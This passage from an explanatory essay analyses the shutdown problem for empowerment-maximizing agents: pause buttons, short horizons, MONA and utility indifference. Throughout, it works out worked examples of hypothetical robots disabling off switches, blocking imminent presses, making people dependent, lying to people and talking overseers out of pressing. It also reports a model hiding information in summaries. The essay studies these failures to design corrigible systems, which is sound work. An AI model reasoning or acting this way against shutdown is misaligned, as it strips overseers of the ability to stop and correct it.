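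After the correction, the robot still enables the pause button unless *p*, *q* or *d* is too large, but the thresholds are much lower. If someone pauses their robot every night, for a third of the time, and *a* = 1, the robot would allow this only if its help at most quadrupled the number of goals they could reach. An upgrade that made it more useful than that would lead it to disable the button, even though the person and the objective had not changed.

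### A press as a chance event

The robot in the button example treats a press as a random event, with the same values of *p* and *q* whether the robot is working well or is about to flood the kitchen. As in the off-switch game, a random press gives the robot no reason to reconsider, so the button has value only because it gives the person another choice.

The measure doesn't require this simplification. Heitzig and Potham's model of human behaviour can depend on the state of the world, so a designer could model a person who presses the button mostly when something is going wrong. The robot would then tolerate more presses, but it would still use its own world model to judge whether something is going wrong. If that model doesn't include the possibility of the kitchen flooding, the robot would treat a press meant to prevent a flood as a pointless loss of help.

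The fixed value of *p* also fits poorly with the rest of the method. Half of the goals in the button example include having the robot paused, and the extra bit is justified only if the person can act on any of the goals. In the 2025 version, the robot predicts what people will do by drawing their goals uniformly at random. If the person in the example acted on goals drawn this way, they would keep the robot paused about half the time. With *p* = 0.5, even the published approximation lets the robot enable the button only if the robot's help adds no more than about two bits. The corrected condition with *a* = 1 lowers this limit to 1.6 bits, which corresponds to tripling the person's options. Heitzig and Potham avoid the problem by choosing *p* directly.

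They suggest a compromise between their method and one in which the robot learns what people want. The robot would start out ignorant of people's goals, update its beliefs as it watched them, and give likelier goals more weight in the sum. It could then learn from button presses. If a person often pressed pause in the evening, the robot would learn that they wanted quiet and give more weight to goals that included it. This would restore some of the reason to wait that the robot has in the off-switch game, but also the risk that it becomes confident about the person's goals and stops deferring to them.

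Another result in the paper suggests a gentler way to handle accidental presses. A person orders the robot to do A or B but gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. If the person's discount factor is 0.99, the robot does best to ask for confirmation once before it obeys. It eventually obeys because the person could never reach the goal otherwise. A pause button with the same safeguard would respond to an accidental press only if the person also confirmed by mistake, so a 10% rate of false alarms would fall to 1%. For a robot worth 10 bits, that is well within the published limit of 1/11 but ten times the corrected limit. Confirmation also wouldn't prevent deliberate pauses, since the person would confirm them every time.

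### Becoming indispensable

The robot's tolerance depends on how much people lose without it, which the robot can influence. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) identifies this influence as a way for an agent to avoid shutdown without disobeying anyone. An obedient agent shuts down on request, and a vigilant person requests shutdown whenever letting the agent continue would leave them worse off than stopping it. But if the agent has arranged things so that stopping it would be a disaster, even a vigilant person has no reason to request shutdown.

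Suppose life without the agent was originally worth 0 to the person. The agent now runs the water supply badly, which is worth −5, but nobody else remembers how to run it. Switching the agent off is therefore worth −20, so the person leaves it on. To rule this out, Carey and Everitt add a third condition, caution, which requires that the expected result of shutting the agent down be no worse than the neutral level, here 0. They prove that an agent benefits the person, or at least does no harm on average, if it obeys, keeps the person vigilant and is cautious. The agent in the example satisfies the first two conditions but not the third.

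Heitzig and Potham's robot has no such condition, but its objective gives it some reason to keep people capable while the pause button works. With *a* = 1, *d* = 10 and *p* = 0.0005, the robot spends almost no time paused, but the paused steps account for a third of its total loss, so it would gain substantially by teaching the person to manage alone.

Once the robot disables the buttons, however, its calculation no longer includes the person's power without the robot. It then has no reason to prevent people from forgetting skills or throwing away their old tools. As they become more dependent, *d* rises, and the robot has less reason to enable the buttons again. A robot that crosses the limit once, perhaps because of a temporary rise in *p*, may therefore never enable them again.

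The robot can also gain by making people dependent on it if that dependence affects how often they pause it. Suppose its help is worth 3 bits and the person pauses it 5% of the time. If the robot let the person's other options decay until a pause meant a loss of 10 bits, and the person therefore stopped pausing it, the robot's total loss would fall by about a quarter, although the person would have gained nothing while it was running. The published example can't show this because its *p* stays the same however large the loss from a pause is.

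A robot can help a person without making them dependent on it. Heitzig and Potham tested the earlier version of their objective in a small simulated grid, where a locked door separates a person from the places they might want to reach. The robot first learned a model of how the person would pursue each possible goal, then learned by trial and error to increase the person's power. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way, without knowing which cell the person wanted to reach.

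The simulation had no pause or destroy button, so it provides no evidence about shutdown. It does show that a robot's help can last after the robot is switched off. Once the robot has opened the door and moved aside, the person loses nothing if someone switches the robot off, so *d* is zero. If someone switched it off while it was still carrying the key, the person would lose access to everything beyond the door. A robot that finishes its jobs therefore has less reason to resist shutdown than one that provides a service for as long as it runs.

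Carey and Everitt's definition of caution is hard to build into an agent because it refers to what the person really values. A designer who could write that down would have much less need for an off switch. As partial substitutes, they mention methods that penalize large or irreversible effects. Such a penalty might stop the robot from taking over the water supply, but it would be less likely to catch a gradual loss of skills, because each day's help adds very little to the loss.

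### Promises and false beliefs

Heitzig and Potham expect their robot to make binding commitments, because people can pursue their goals better when they know how it will react. But they prove that, with one fully rational person, the robot's best commitment is to the policy it would have chosen anyway, so committing wouldn't make it obey a pause button it would otherwise ignore. A robot that would refuse a pause gains by announcing its refusal in advance. That would be more honest than leaving the person with a button that appears to work, but it wouldn't help them stop the robot.

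The same objective can reward deception. The researchers list strategic manipulation of people's beliefs as a possible effect of their measure. The 2025 version gives an example in which two people each decide whether to cooperate. If both cooperate, each reaches their goal with probability 3/4. If only one does, that person succeeds with probability 1/3 and the other is certain to succeed. If neither does, each succeeds with probability 1/6.

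A person who expects the other to refuse does better by cooperating, since 1/3 is more than 1/6. The robot can therefore falsely tell each person that the other will refuse. Both then cooperate, and each has a 3/4 chance of success. With ζ = 2 and ξ = η = 1, the robot's loss is 3.6, compared with 10 if they had correct beliefs and only one cooperated. The lie leaves one person better off and the other worse off, but it scores better because the measure gives weight to equality.

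The button example contains no false beliefs, but its formulas show what the robot would gain from them. Lowering *p* or *q* reduces the robot's loss if the corresponding button is enabled and the robot's help is worth more than about one bit. The robot could persuade the person that pausing is dangerous, or let each of two supervisors think that the other is watching. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalizing the robot for differences between what people believe about each other's behaviour and what the robot's own model predicts. This would discourage the lie to the two cooperators, and probably also misleading the supervisors. It would not cover lies about the robot's own faults, which matter most when someone is deciding whether to switch it off.

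### Maximizing less, and planning to fail

Heitzig and Potham propose two general safeguards, neither designed specifically to protect the pause button. The first is to limit how hard the robot maximizes. The proof about the buttons assumes a robot that always takes the best option, but the robot they propose chooses at random, with better options more likely. Its odds between two options are the ratio of their expected losses raised to a power β, the degree of maximization. They limit maximization because the measure will almost certainly miss some aspects of power, and a robot that maximized it fully might sacrifice them.

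This randomness softens close decisions but has little effect on clear ones. Suppose β = 5, as in the 2025 simulation, *a* = 1, and the robot's policy for the pause button is a single choice. If the robot's help is worth 3 bits and the person pauses it 20% of the time, a full maximizer would disable the button, while the softer robot leaves it enabled about 29% of the time. If its help is worth 10 bits and the person pauses it 1% of the time, the odds that the softer robot disables the button are more than 5,000 to 1. Randomness can also lead the robot to disable a button it should keep. If the person never pauses the robot, keeping the button adds a bit and loses nothing, but the softer robot still disables it about 3% of the time.

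A lower β would make refusals rarer but mistakes of every kind more common. The 2025 version describes a robot that opens boxes of switches, some of which destroy the world. A robot that maximizes less strongly is more likely to flip a world-destroying switch by accident. As a compromise, the paper suggests that the robot plan as if it will make many mistakes later, but choose its present action more carefully.

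A language model can also have trouble following a limit on maximization. Heitzig describes an agent built on Claude Opus 4.6 with written instructions to increase human empowerment but not to maximize it. The agent frequently forgets the second instruction and tells people it is trying to maximize human empowerment. This is an anecdote about one agent, and it concerns what the agent tells people more than what it does. The robot in the proofs would have the limit in its decision rule, not in a written instruction.

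The other safeguard is to make the robot plan for its own failure. The designer adds to the world model a small chance that the robot will stop working at each step, whatever the robot has learned about its own reliability. Heitzig and Potham propose this to discourage plans that make people depend on the robot. This safeguard has almost no direct effect on the pause button. If *f* is the chance of permanent failure at each step, the limit on *p* rises only by a factor of 1/(1 − *f*), so a 5% chance of failure raises a limit of 0.001 to about 0.00105.

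The indirect effect could be larger. A robot that expects to break down has a reason to teach people, write things down and leave spare keys, even after it has disabled its buttons. If this reduced the power people lose in its absence from 10 bits to about 3.5, the robot would accept being paused a tenth of the time. The assumption that it will break down therefore counteracts people's growing dependence on it, though nobody has tested whether a trained robot would respond this way.

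The designer can also add a chance that the robot becomes corrupted and starts to *minimize* human power. A working off switch is then valuable to the robot's own objective, because it could protect people from what the robot might become. How much it is worth depends on why people press it. Take *a* = 1 and suppose that a person has 12 bits of power with a healthy robot, 2 bits without a robot and none with a corrupted one. The robot can decide now whether to leave a destroy button that it could not disable later. (The extra bits from the button itself are ignored here.)

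If the person presses at random, a healthy robot is as likely to be destroyed as a corrupted one, and the robot leaves the button enabled only if it thinks the chance of corruption is above 25%. But if the person always destroys a corrupted robot and mistakenly destroys a healthy one less than about 3% of the time, a 1% chance of corruption is enough for the robot to leave the button enabled. Planning for corruption therefore works far better when the robot's model assumes that the person is more likely to press the button if the robot is corrupted. The model in the button example does not assume this.

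Whether a corrupted robot can disable the button also matters. In Heitzig and Potham's example, a running robot can disable either button whenever the person hasn't just pressed it, and a corrupted robot would do so at the first opportunity. A robot that planned for this would gain little from keeping a button that its corrupted self could disable. It would have more reason to help people install a button out of its reach, unless it expected them to press the button too often while the robot was still working properly.

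## Limiting how far ahead the agent looks

The remedies described so far change whose empowerment the robot maximizes. A designer can also keep the objective and shorten the time it covers. If an agent computes empowerment over only a few steps, a switch that people rarely press barely lowers its score, so a small penalty may be enough to stop it from tampering with the switch.

### A switch pressed once in fifty steps

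Put the floor robot on an open grid, and let a person press its off switch with probability 0.02 at each step, whatever the robot does. In *n* steps the robot can reach 2*n*² + 2*n* + 1 cells. It is still running at the end with probability 0.98ⁿ, and if it is off, its sensors give one reading wherever it went. By disabling the switch it gains

$$(1 - 0.98^n)\,\log_2(2n^2 + 2n + 1)$$

bits. The last column of the table supposes that disabling the switch also closes off part of the floor, and gives the smallest number of cells that the robot would accept in exchange.

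| Horizon *n* | Cells within reach | Gain from disabling the switch (bits) | Fewest cells it would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.05 | 5 |
| 5 | 61 | 0.57 | 42 |
| 15 | 481 | 2.33 | 96 |
| 50 | 5,101 | 7.83 | 23 |

With a one-step horizon, the robot would not give up any of the cells it could reach to remove the switch, but with a 50-step horizon it would give up all but 23 of 5,101. The robot gains more from removing the switch when the horizon is longer because a press is more likely within that time (64% at 50 steps) and the robot has more control to lose.

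The table treats "off" as a single observation, which is the harshest assumption. Suppose instead that the robot's position and clock freeze when it stops, and that it can still read both. The moves it made before the press then affect what it senses, and the gain from disabling the switch falls to 0.27 bits when the robot looks five steps ahead and 2.3 bits when it looks fifty steps ahead. When it looks one step ahead, the gain stays at 0.05 bits if the press comes before the move.

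Even 0.05 bits is more than nothing. If disabling the switch costs the robot nothing, a one-step horizon does not stop it.

### Why both time settings need a limit

A short horizon has little effect if the agent adds up its scores over a long future. In the long-run comparison from the off-switch game, with a one-step horizon and a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the robot gets 232 discounted bits with the switch disabled and 76 with it live. With γ = 0.5, the robot loses only 0.18 bits by leaving the switch live. Combining a greedy rule with a long horizon is the opposite mistake, and it gives the 7.83 bits in the last row of the table.

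In Ji and colleagues' version, a designer could shorten both settings by lowering γ. Their score has no hard cut-off, though, so a distant press loses weight but never drops out of the calculation. With γ = 0.8, for example, there is still a 1% chance that the random stopping time lies 20 or more steps away.

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, works out how patient an agent must be before it removes a threat of shutdown. The agent earns a fixed reward at every step and faces a chance *p* of permanent shutdown. It can spend one step, without reward, on ending that threat for good, and the attempt always succeeds. If there is no further cost, this pays only when

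$$\gamma > \frac{1 - \sqrt{p}}{1 - p}$$

With *p* = 0.02, the threshold is about γ = 0.88. Above the threshold, the amount of reward the agent will give up rises steeply. The agent would give up a further 3.7 steps' worth of reward at γ = 0.9 and *p* = 0.1, and almost 49 at γ = 0.99 and *p* = 0.01. An agent with γ = 0.5 leaves the switch alone even if the chance of shutdown is one half at each step.

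This threshold does not carry over directly to empowerment. Saklakov's agent loses a step of reward while it deals with the switch, but an empowerment maximizer scores the state it is in, whatever action it takes there. A robot on the open floor has 2.28 bits whether it spends the step walking or cutting a wire, so any γ above zero is enough to make tampering worthwhile. Roughly the same threshold applies if the robot must pass through a state of very low empowerment to reach the switch. A switch at the back of a cramped cupboard, where the robot can do almost nothing else, would be safer from a robot with a low γ than a switch on an open wall.

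### Bridges and tunnels built one step at a time

*Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2014) gives reason to doubt that making an agent choose one step ahead will prevent it from carrying out a long plan, as the remedy intends. In the paper, an agent in a world of blocks modelled loosely on Minecraft could walk, pick up or place a neighbouring block, destroy the block it was carrying, or do nothing. For each of its 12 actions, it simulated 1,000 random sequences of 15 actions from the state that would follow, and counted the different places where they ended. It then took the action with the highest count. The horizon was 15 steps, but the agent compared only the states one step away.

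In one world, a stream of lava cut the agent off from most of the ground. Touching the lava killed the agent, and its move commands then had no effect. The agent usually fetched a block from a safe distance, placed it over the stream and crossed. The program contained no description of a bridge, but holding a block increased the number of places the agent could reach within 15 steps, and placing the block increased it further.

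In another world, which had no lava, an agent that could climb one block at a time dug into the ground and built staircases from what it dug up. In a typical run, its empowerment kept rising until about turn 700, more than 40 times its horizon. Short-sighted steps can add up to a long project if each step raises the score, or at least if the agent's random choices among actions with nearly equal scores get it through periods when the score doesn't rise.

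Tampering with a switch can meet this condition. Suppose the floor robot has a five-step horizon and the switch is on one of the cells, where one action disables it. Far from the switch, the robot's empowerment is 5.36 bits. On the switch's cell it is 5.69 bits, because some of the robot's five-step sequences now begin by disabling the switch and are at risk for only one step. Once the robot has disabled the switch, its empowerment is 5.93 bits. A robot that looks one step ahead can therefore keep increasing its empowerment by moving to the switch and then disabling it. This increase begins four cells from the switch. Any farther away, the robot cannot reach the switch, disable it and benefit within its horizon, so moving closer does not increase its empowerment.

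Limiting the horizon therefore shrinks the area from which the switch attracts the robot. A designer can strengthen this effect by placing the switch well outside the robot's work area, or by making some stage of the tampering lower the robot's score. The non-climbing agent in the block world shows how such a drop can stop an agent from carrying out a plan. It usually stayed where it was because a hole it could not climb out of would have put many places out of reach.

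### The press that is already coming

In a third world, lava spread from one corner by one block every five turns. At first the agents barely reacted, because the lava cut off few of the places they could reach. They wandered to the middle, dug and moved blocks. Their scores began to fall around turn 10, and the gaps between good and bad actions widened as the lava came closer. Most agents then put a block down at the level of the lava and stood on it. Others sealed themselves underground and dug tunnels, or stopped the flow with a dam and a trench. No agent died in about 50 trials.

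A short-sighted agent treats a shutdown in the same way: it ignores a distant one and evades a close one. Suppose a person announces that they will press the switch at step 1,000. A robot with the block-world agent's settings has no reason to prepare before about step 984, but after that the press lies within its horizon. Even a one-step horizon includes a press on the next step. Suppose the floor robot looks one step ahead and sees a hand that will press the switch with 90% probability. Its empowerment is 0.23 bits if it doesn't interfere and 2.32 bits if it blocks the hand. It would block the hand even if that left it with only two of its five cells, although it would not have given up one cell to remove the same switch when presses were rare.

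Years of good behaviour are therefore weak evidence of how the robot will react to the first serious attempt to shut it down, as with the agent that can already block any button press.

A robot can evade shutdown at the last moment only if it has enough time. If it notices the danger 15 steps ahead but needs 20 steps to reach the only place where it could prevent the shutdown, it is too late. A far-sighted robot would have stayed close to that place. The lava was easy to evade because it was slow and the agent's model predicted its path exactly. A robot could not dodge a remote stop that acts between two of its steps without visible warning. Limiting how far ahead the robot looks therefore works better with a fast switch than with a person who has to walk across the room to stop it.

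The effect of a short horizon also depends on how much the agent can do in one step. Five steps might be half a second for a motor controller, but a software agent might write and run a whole program in one step. A short horizon doesn't protect against a single action that disables the off switch, or against a single well-chosen lie to the person who operates it. It also gives the agent no reason to repair a broken switch.

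The block-world experiments support these conclusions only by analogy. The agent faced lava rather than a person trying to stop it, and the world contained no chance events. Salge and colleagues note that their sampling method would not work directly in a noisy world, so it could not have handled a switch that somebody presses 2% of the time.

### Training an agent to optimize one step

Much of the recent work on short-sighted agents concerns ordinary rewards. In *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) train an agent to maximize only the reward for its next action. That reward includes an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The agent can then learn plans that the overseer understands and approves of, but training gives it no incentive to set up a later payoff that the overseer did not foresee. The researchers prove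 that such an agent has no incentive, when choosing an action, to control any later state or reward, whereas an agent trained in the usual way has an incentive to control them all.

In one of their tests, a camera works much like an off switch. On a small grid, an agent earns 1 point for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 for each step it takes. The camera watches the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. An agent that blocks the camera with a second box can score with both. Agents that optimized over enough steps learned to do this, while the agent that optimized a single step, guided by approval, pushed one box in and let the episode end.

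The camera example also shows a weakness in a related idea, which is to make an agent care only about what happens before an episode ends. This limits the agent only if it cannot change when the episode ends. The far-sighted agents disabled the device that would have stopped them, because an extra box was worth almost a hundred extra steps. A fixed clock that the agent cannot alter would be a firmer limit, but the agent would still have a motive to avoid shutdown early in the episode. In a 50-step episode with the 2% switch, a robot that adds up one-step scores loses about 44 bits to the switch at the start of the episode, but only 0.05 bits on the last step.

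An empowerment maximizer that looks one step ahead is still not a MONA agent, because its score contains a forecast. A 15-step empowerment value is a judgement about the future made by a formula instead of a person, and the formula gives a high score to disabling the switch. Farquhar and colleagues tested something similar in a task where a language model first summarized a loan application and then decided on it. They replaced the overseer's judgement of the summary with the result a frozen copy of the model got when it finished the task. The model learned to hide the applicant's nationality in the tone of its summaries, as it had under ordinary training. Approval has to depend on how the plan looks to an overseer, not on how it turns out. The block-world agent doesn't meet this requirement because it rates its actions by simulating their outcomes.

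A designer could combine the two methods, though nobody has tested this, by using one-step empowerment as the immediate reward and an overseer's approval for anything beyond that step. The robot might then build a bridge because the overseer thought it was a good idea. It would still gain from blocking an imminent shutdown unless the overseer's disapproval outweighed the empowerment it would lose, and it would have an incentive to mislead the overseer about the action they were judging.

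### Looking ahead without comparing lifespans

Another approach lets the agent plan over long periods but stops it from preferring a later shutdown to an earlier one. Thorstad describes agents that Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained in 2026 to have preferences only between histories of the same length. In their grid worlds, an agent collects coins and can press a button that delays its shutdown. A conventionally trained agent often learns to press the button when this brings more coins. The new agents choose at random between a short game and a long one, and collect as many coins as they can in the game they choose.

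Thorstad objects that the loss in performance has no upper limit. However many coins the longer game offers, the agent still plays the short one about half the time. Some longer histories are better because the agent can do more good in them.

Empowerment maximizers pose a further problem because the threat of shutdown already lowers their score. For example, consider two histories of ten steps each, in which nobody presses the switch. In the first, the robot stays beside a person who might have pressed it, and in the second it stays across the room. The first has lower empowerment at every step, so the robot prefers the second and keeps away from the person. To prevent this, the designer would also have to exclude possible presses from the empowerment calculation, as the game companion's trust rule was meant to do, and this would have all the drawbacks of that rule.

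### What short sight costs

Thornley (2024), in *The Shutdown Problem*, proves that patience trades off against shutdownability, because a more patient agent will sacrifice more to manipulate its shutdown button. For an empowerment-maximizing agent, being off is worth zero bits at every step, just like being stuck. If a robot will accept a few steps in a narrow corridor to reach a large hall, it will accept the same few steps to avoid being switched off in front of the hall's door. The designer can't change the discount factor γ to make the robot less willing to avoid shutdown without also making it less willing to cross the corridor.

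A robot that looks only a short way ahead is of limited use. For example, it will not cross a cramped passage longer than its horizon, whatever lies on the other side. Farquhar and colleagues accept a similar limitation in their method. It would probably never find a move like AlphaGo's "Move 37" in Go, which baffled experts, because no overseer would have approved the move in advance. They do not recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, but present it as preparation for far more capable ones.

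Many empowerment agents already look only a short way ahead, for practical reasons. With 12 actions there are about 15 quadrillion sequences of 15 steps, so Salge and colleagues sampled a thousand. Salge and Polani consider it an advantage that empowerment needs only a short-term model of what the robot's actions do. But this protection exists only because looking further ahead takes so much computation. Salge and colleagues list longer horizons among their aims for future work, and a method that achieved them would strengthen the agent's incentive to tamper even if the objective stayed the same.

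Limiting how far ahead an agent looks may also make it treat people worse. In *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) argue that agents sometimes gain options in the short term by restricting others, but that this often backfires over longer periods because capable partners give everyone more options. On that view, a short horizon removes a robot's reason to leave people free and able to help it. The argument is conceptual, without supporting experiments, and it applies only where the robot really depends on people. A robot that could repair and charge itself would have less reason to keep people free and able to help, even if it looked further ahead.

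For a robot that maximizes *human* power, a shorter planning depth does make the buttons safer. Under the corrected conditions from the previous section, with *a* = 1 and help worth 10 bits, lowering the robot's discount factor from 0.99 to 0.1 raises the highest chance of destruction that the robot would accept from about 0.0000025 per step to 0.002. The highest chance of a pause that it would accept rises from 0.001 to 0.01, which is still low if the owner often wants to pause the robot.

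The same change makes the robot give almost no weight to later harm. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* considers a robot that can give a person the means to hurt themselves. Those means increase what the person can do now, and only a robot that values the person's future power weighs that gain against the possible injury. With a discount factor of 0.1, an injury ten steps away counts for one ten-billionth of what it would count for today. The robot would hand over the key to the medicine cupboard because the key gives the person one more option now.

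## Compensating the agent for being switched off

A robot that looks only one step ahead still stops people from switching it off, because staying on has some value to it and being off has none. A designer can remove that difference by adding to the robot's score whenever a person switches it off. If the addition exactly offsets the loss, the robot scores the same whether or not anyone presses the switch. Stuart Armstrong described this idea, called utility indifference, in 2010. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) adapted it to agents that learn their values from people, to stop them from manipulating the learning.

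### The correction

Soares and colleagues, who include Armstrong, analyse the idea in a model with three steps. The agent takes an action *a*₁, observes whether somebody has pressed the button (*o*), and takes a second action *a*₂. It has one utility function for normal operation, *U_N*, and another that rewards shutting down after a press, *U_S*. The combined utility is

$$U(a_1, o, a_2) = \begin{cases} U_N(a_1, o, a_2) & \text{if nobody presses} \\ U_S(a_1, o, a_2) + f(a_1) & \text{if somebody presses} \end{cases}$$

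where the correction *f* is the indifference term:

$$f(a_1) = \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{no press};\, a_1] - \mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \text{press};\, a_1]$$

The first part of the correction *f* gives the agent the reward it would expect if nobody pressed the button. The second part subtracts the reward it expects from shutting down, so that it isn't rewarded twice after a press. If carrying on is worth 4 and an orderly shutdown is worth 1, the correction is 3, and the agent expects a total of 4 whether or not the button is pressed. The correction depends only on the first action, so the agent can't change it after the press. It can still get the 1 for shutting down, so it shuts down.

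### A credit of 4 bits

In the 16-outcome example, a 10% chance of a press lowered the robot's score from 4 bits to 3.6. If the robot is credited with 4 bits for being switched off, its average score is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 4 = 4 bits again. The average is the same if the chance of a press is 1% or 90%, so the robot gains nothing by changing that chance.

The credit has to change with the robot's situation. If it were 4 bits everywhere, a robot in a hall with 64 outcomes (6 bits) would lose 2 bits from a press and try to prevent it. In a cupboard with four outcomes (2 bits), it would gain 2 bits and try to cause a press. The credit also has to be given only for a press. A robot that falls down the stairs gets none, so it still has a reason to avoid them.

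A planner needs a much larger credit. In the long-run example from the off-switch game, a 1% chance of a press at each step cut the planner's total from 400 discounted bits to 201, and a single credit of 4 bits would raise that only to 203. To offset the loss, the planner needs 400 bits at the moment of the press, or 4 bits for every step it spends switched off. The per-step credit also works for interruptions, because it matches the length of the pause. This planner loses about 38 bits in a ten-step pause, so if the designer gave it the full 400, it would provoke people into pausing it.

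### Why the credit stays outside the capacity formula

The bonus for being switched off should not go inside the empowerment formula, although it may seem simpler to treat "off" as an outcome with a bonus there. The formula finds a mixture of actions that the agent never carries out, so it would count bonuses for button presses that the agent could cause, even if it doesn't cause them.

Suppose the robot has a 17th action that turns it off, and the designer adds 4 bits to that outcome inside the maximization. The maximum becomes log₂(16 + 2⁴) = 5 bits, reached by a mixture of actions in which the robot turns itself off half the time. A place with such a switch would score one bit higher than the same place without one, so the robot would seek out switches. If instead a person presses the switch after four of the robot's 16 actions, the score becomes log₂(12 + 2⁴) = 4.81 bits, so the robot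 would score higher near someone it could provoke than with no switch at all. The bonus compensates the robot correctly only if the press is pure chance, because then no mixture of actions changes how often the robot receives the bonus.

The designer should therefore compute empowerment first and then add the credit to the value of the resulting state. However, if a press can come within the horizon, the running state is worth only 3.6 bits. A credit of 3.6 bits makes the robot indifferent to the press, but disabling the switch would still raise its score to 4 bits, so the designer also has to keep possible presses from lowering the empowerment value.

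### Leaving presses out of the calculation

One way is to compute empowerment only over futures in which nobody presses:

$$E^{\text{no press}}(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(A; O \mid s, \text{no press})$$

If presses are random, this is 4 bits with or without a working switch. The game companion's trust assumption has the same effect, since it removes the player's dangerous shots from the average. Soares and colleagues prove more generally that, until the button is pressed, a compensated agent acts exactly like an ordinary agent that believes nobody will press it.

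The floor robot that trusted its overseer moved to a corner once it learned that the overseer stopped it 30% of the time. A compensated robot can learn the same figure and stay, because being near the overseer is worth 2.32 bits to it however often the overseer stops it.

Excluding futures in which the person presses the switch works less well when the press depends on what the robot does. If the person presses it after four particular actions, only the other 12 count toward the robot's score, which is then 3.58 bits. Disabling the switch would raise the score by 0.42 bits, more than the 0.30 bits it would add without the correction.

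Armstrong's later formulation avoids this problem. *Indifference utility functions* assumes a small chance that a press fails to change the agent's utility from *u* to *v*, and sets the compensation to

$$C = \mathbb{E}(u \mid \text{press, change fails}) - \mathbb{E}(v \mid \text{press, change succeeds})$$

Both terms now assume the button is pressed, so the comparison is with a future in which pressing it does nothing. For empowerment, this means counting the outcomes the robot would have if every press failed. All 16 actions then keep their outcomes, so the score is 4 bits whatever rule the person follows.

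### A tie that anything can break

The correction makes a working switch and a broken one equally good for the robot, so any other difference determines whether it disables the switch. If cutting the wire would remove one of the robot's 16 outcomes, its score would fall from 4 bits to 3.91, so it leaves the wire alone. This is an improvement on the uncompensated planner, which would give up 11 of the 16 outcomes to remove a 1% risk.

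But suppose the box that houses the switch blocks a path, and removing it gives the robot a 17th outcome. Its score rises by about a tenth of a bit, to 4.09 bits. The robot gains nothing from disabling the switch itself, but it removes the box for this small increase, even if doing so makes shutdown impossible forever.

For the same reason, the robot won't repair a broken switch if doing so leaves it even slightly worse off. If it would lose one outcome by holding a loose wire in place, it lets the wire hang. It also doesn't tell anyone about the fault, because that takes time it could spend getting to a better position.

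Soares and colleagues show that the problem extends to anything the agent builds. In their example, the agent writes software for heavy machinery on a construction site. It could make the machines stop when somebody presses the agent's shutdown button, but it won't if doing so causes even the slightest inconvenience. Penalizing the agent for machines that keep running doesn't help, because the correction cancels the penalty. Suppose *U_S* is −1,000 if the machines keep running after a press, and leaving out the stop mechanism raises the value of normal operation from 4 to 4.09. The correction becomes 1,004.09, so the agent expects 4.09 whether or not anyone presses the button.

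According to Soares and colleagues, Armstrong's own version avoids this failure but still makes the agent act as if it had false beliefs, so it takes bad gambles. For example, a robot that will almost certainly be switched off tonight might spend the day crawling through a narrow passage toward a hall it will never reach.

### Arranging to be switched off after bad news

The version that Soares and colleagues analyse can also reward the agent for causing its switch to be pressed. Suppose a robot is about to go through a door that is equally likely to lead to the 6-bit hall or the 2-bit cupboard, so it expects 4 bits on average. Before going through, it can build a small arm that presses its switch if it ends up in the cupboard. The switch then stays unpressed only if the robot reaches the hall. If the switch is pressed, the correction gives the robot the value it would expect without a press,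 which is now 6 bits. The robot therefore builds the arm, because it then expects 6 bits wherever the door leads, instead of an average of 4.

An agent that can't reach its switch could get the same result by committing itself to do something destructive after bad luck, so that people switch it off. The agent can also have an incentive to prevent shutdown. If the overseer tends to press the switch when the robot reaches the hall, the futures without a press all lead to the cupboard, and the robot expects only 2 bits. It would gain another 2 bits by talking the overseer out of this habit, which is the kind of manipulation that a shutdown remedy should prevent.

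Soares and colleagues suggest that counterfactual reasoning might solve this, and Armstrong's later formula works in the example. If the arm presses the switch in the cupboard, the robot is compensated with the 2 bits it would have had there if the press had failed. The average is 4 bits with or without the arm. But the formula doesn't help with the box in the path, because the robot still values the future as if presses had no effect.

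### Errors in the credit

Empowerment is hard to compute in all but the simplest worlds, so in practice a designer would have to estimate the credit. If the designer credits 4.5 bits for a state that the robot values at 4, the robot gains half a bit by getting itself switched off, and if the credit is 3.5, it gains half a bit by preventing this. Such errors are larger for a robot that plans ahead, since a 1% error in a 400-bit credit is 4 bits, as much as a whole step of full control.

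Much of this error would cancel if the credit came from the agent's own estimates. *Indifference and compensatory rewards* defines the credit as the difference between the agent's own valuations of its future before and after the change. A robot that overestimates the value of staying on as 4.5 bits would also receive a credit of 4.5 bits for stopping. But the credit has to be based on the same estimate that guides the robot's choices. If the designer fixes the credits at the factory and the robot keeps learning about its surroundings, the two estimates diverge.

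### Preferences only between futures of equal length

In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley distinguishes two ways of having no preference. An agent that is indifferent between two options will choose whichever one gets slightly better, just as someone choosing between identical cups of coffee will buy the one that becomes a penny cheaper. An agent with a *preferential gap* may still have no preference after a small improvement. For example, a penny off the fare doesn't settle whether to move to Lisbon. The 4-bit credit makes the agent indifferent, so a 17th outcome can determine which option it chooses.

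Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes that the agent should have preferences only between futures of the same length, where length means the time until it receives a shutdown signal. The agent can prefer one future to another if the signal comes at step 100 in both, but it has no preference if the signal comes at step 100 in one and step 200 in the other, however good either future is. In Thornley's definition, an agent lacks a preference between two options if it chooses between them at random.

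This seems to imply that the agent would resist shutdown at random. Thornley answers that a competent agent never chooses between two certain lengths, because it could be shut down at any step whatever it does. Its options differ only in how likely each length is. Under some further assumptions about rational choice, Thornley proves that such an agent never gives anything up to make one length more likely than another.

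In the paper's example, an agent that cares only about paperclips can allow shutdown or resist it. If it allows shutdown, it makes one paperclip now and has a 10% chance of surviving to make two more. If it resists, it makes none now but has a 90% chance of surviving to make two later. Resisting gives 1.8 paperclips on average and allowing gives 1.2, so an ordinary maximizer resists. Thornley's agent instead compares the options separately for early and late shutdown. Allowing gives one paperclip rather than none if shutdown comes early, and three rather than two if it comes late, so the agent allows shutdown.

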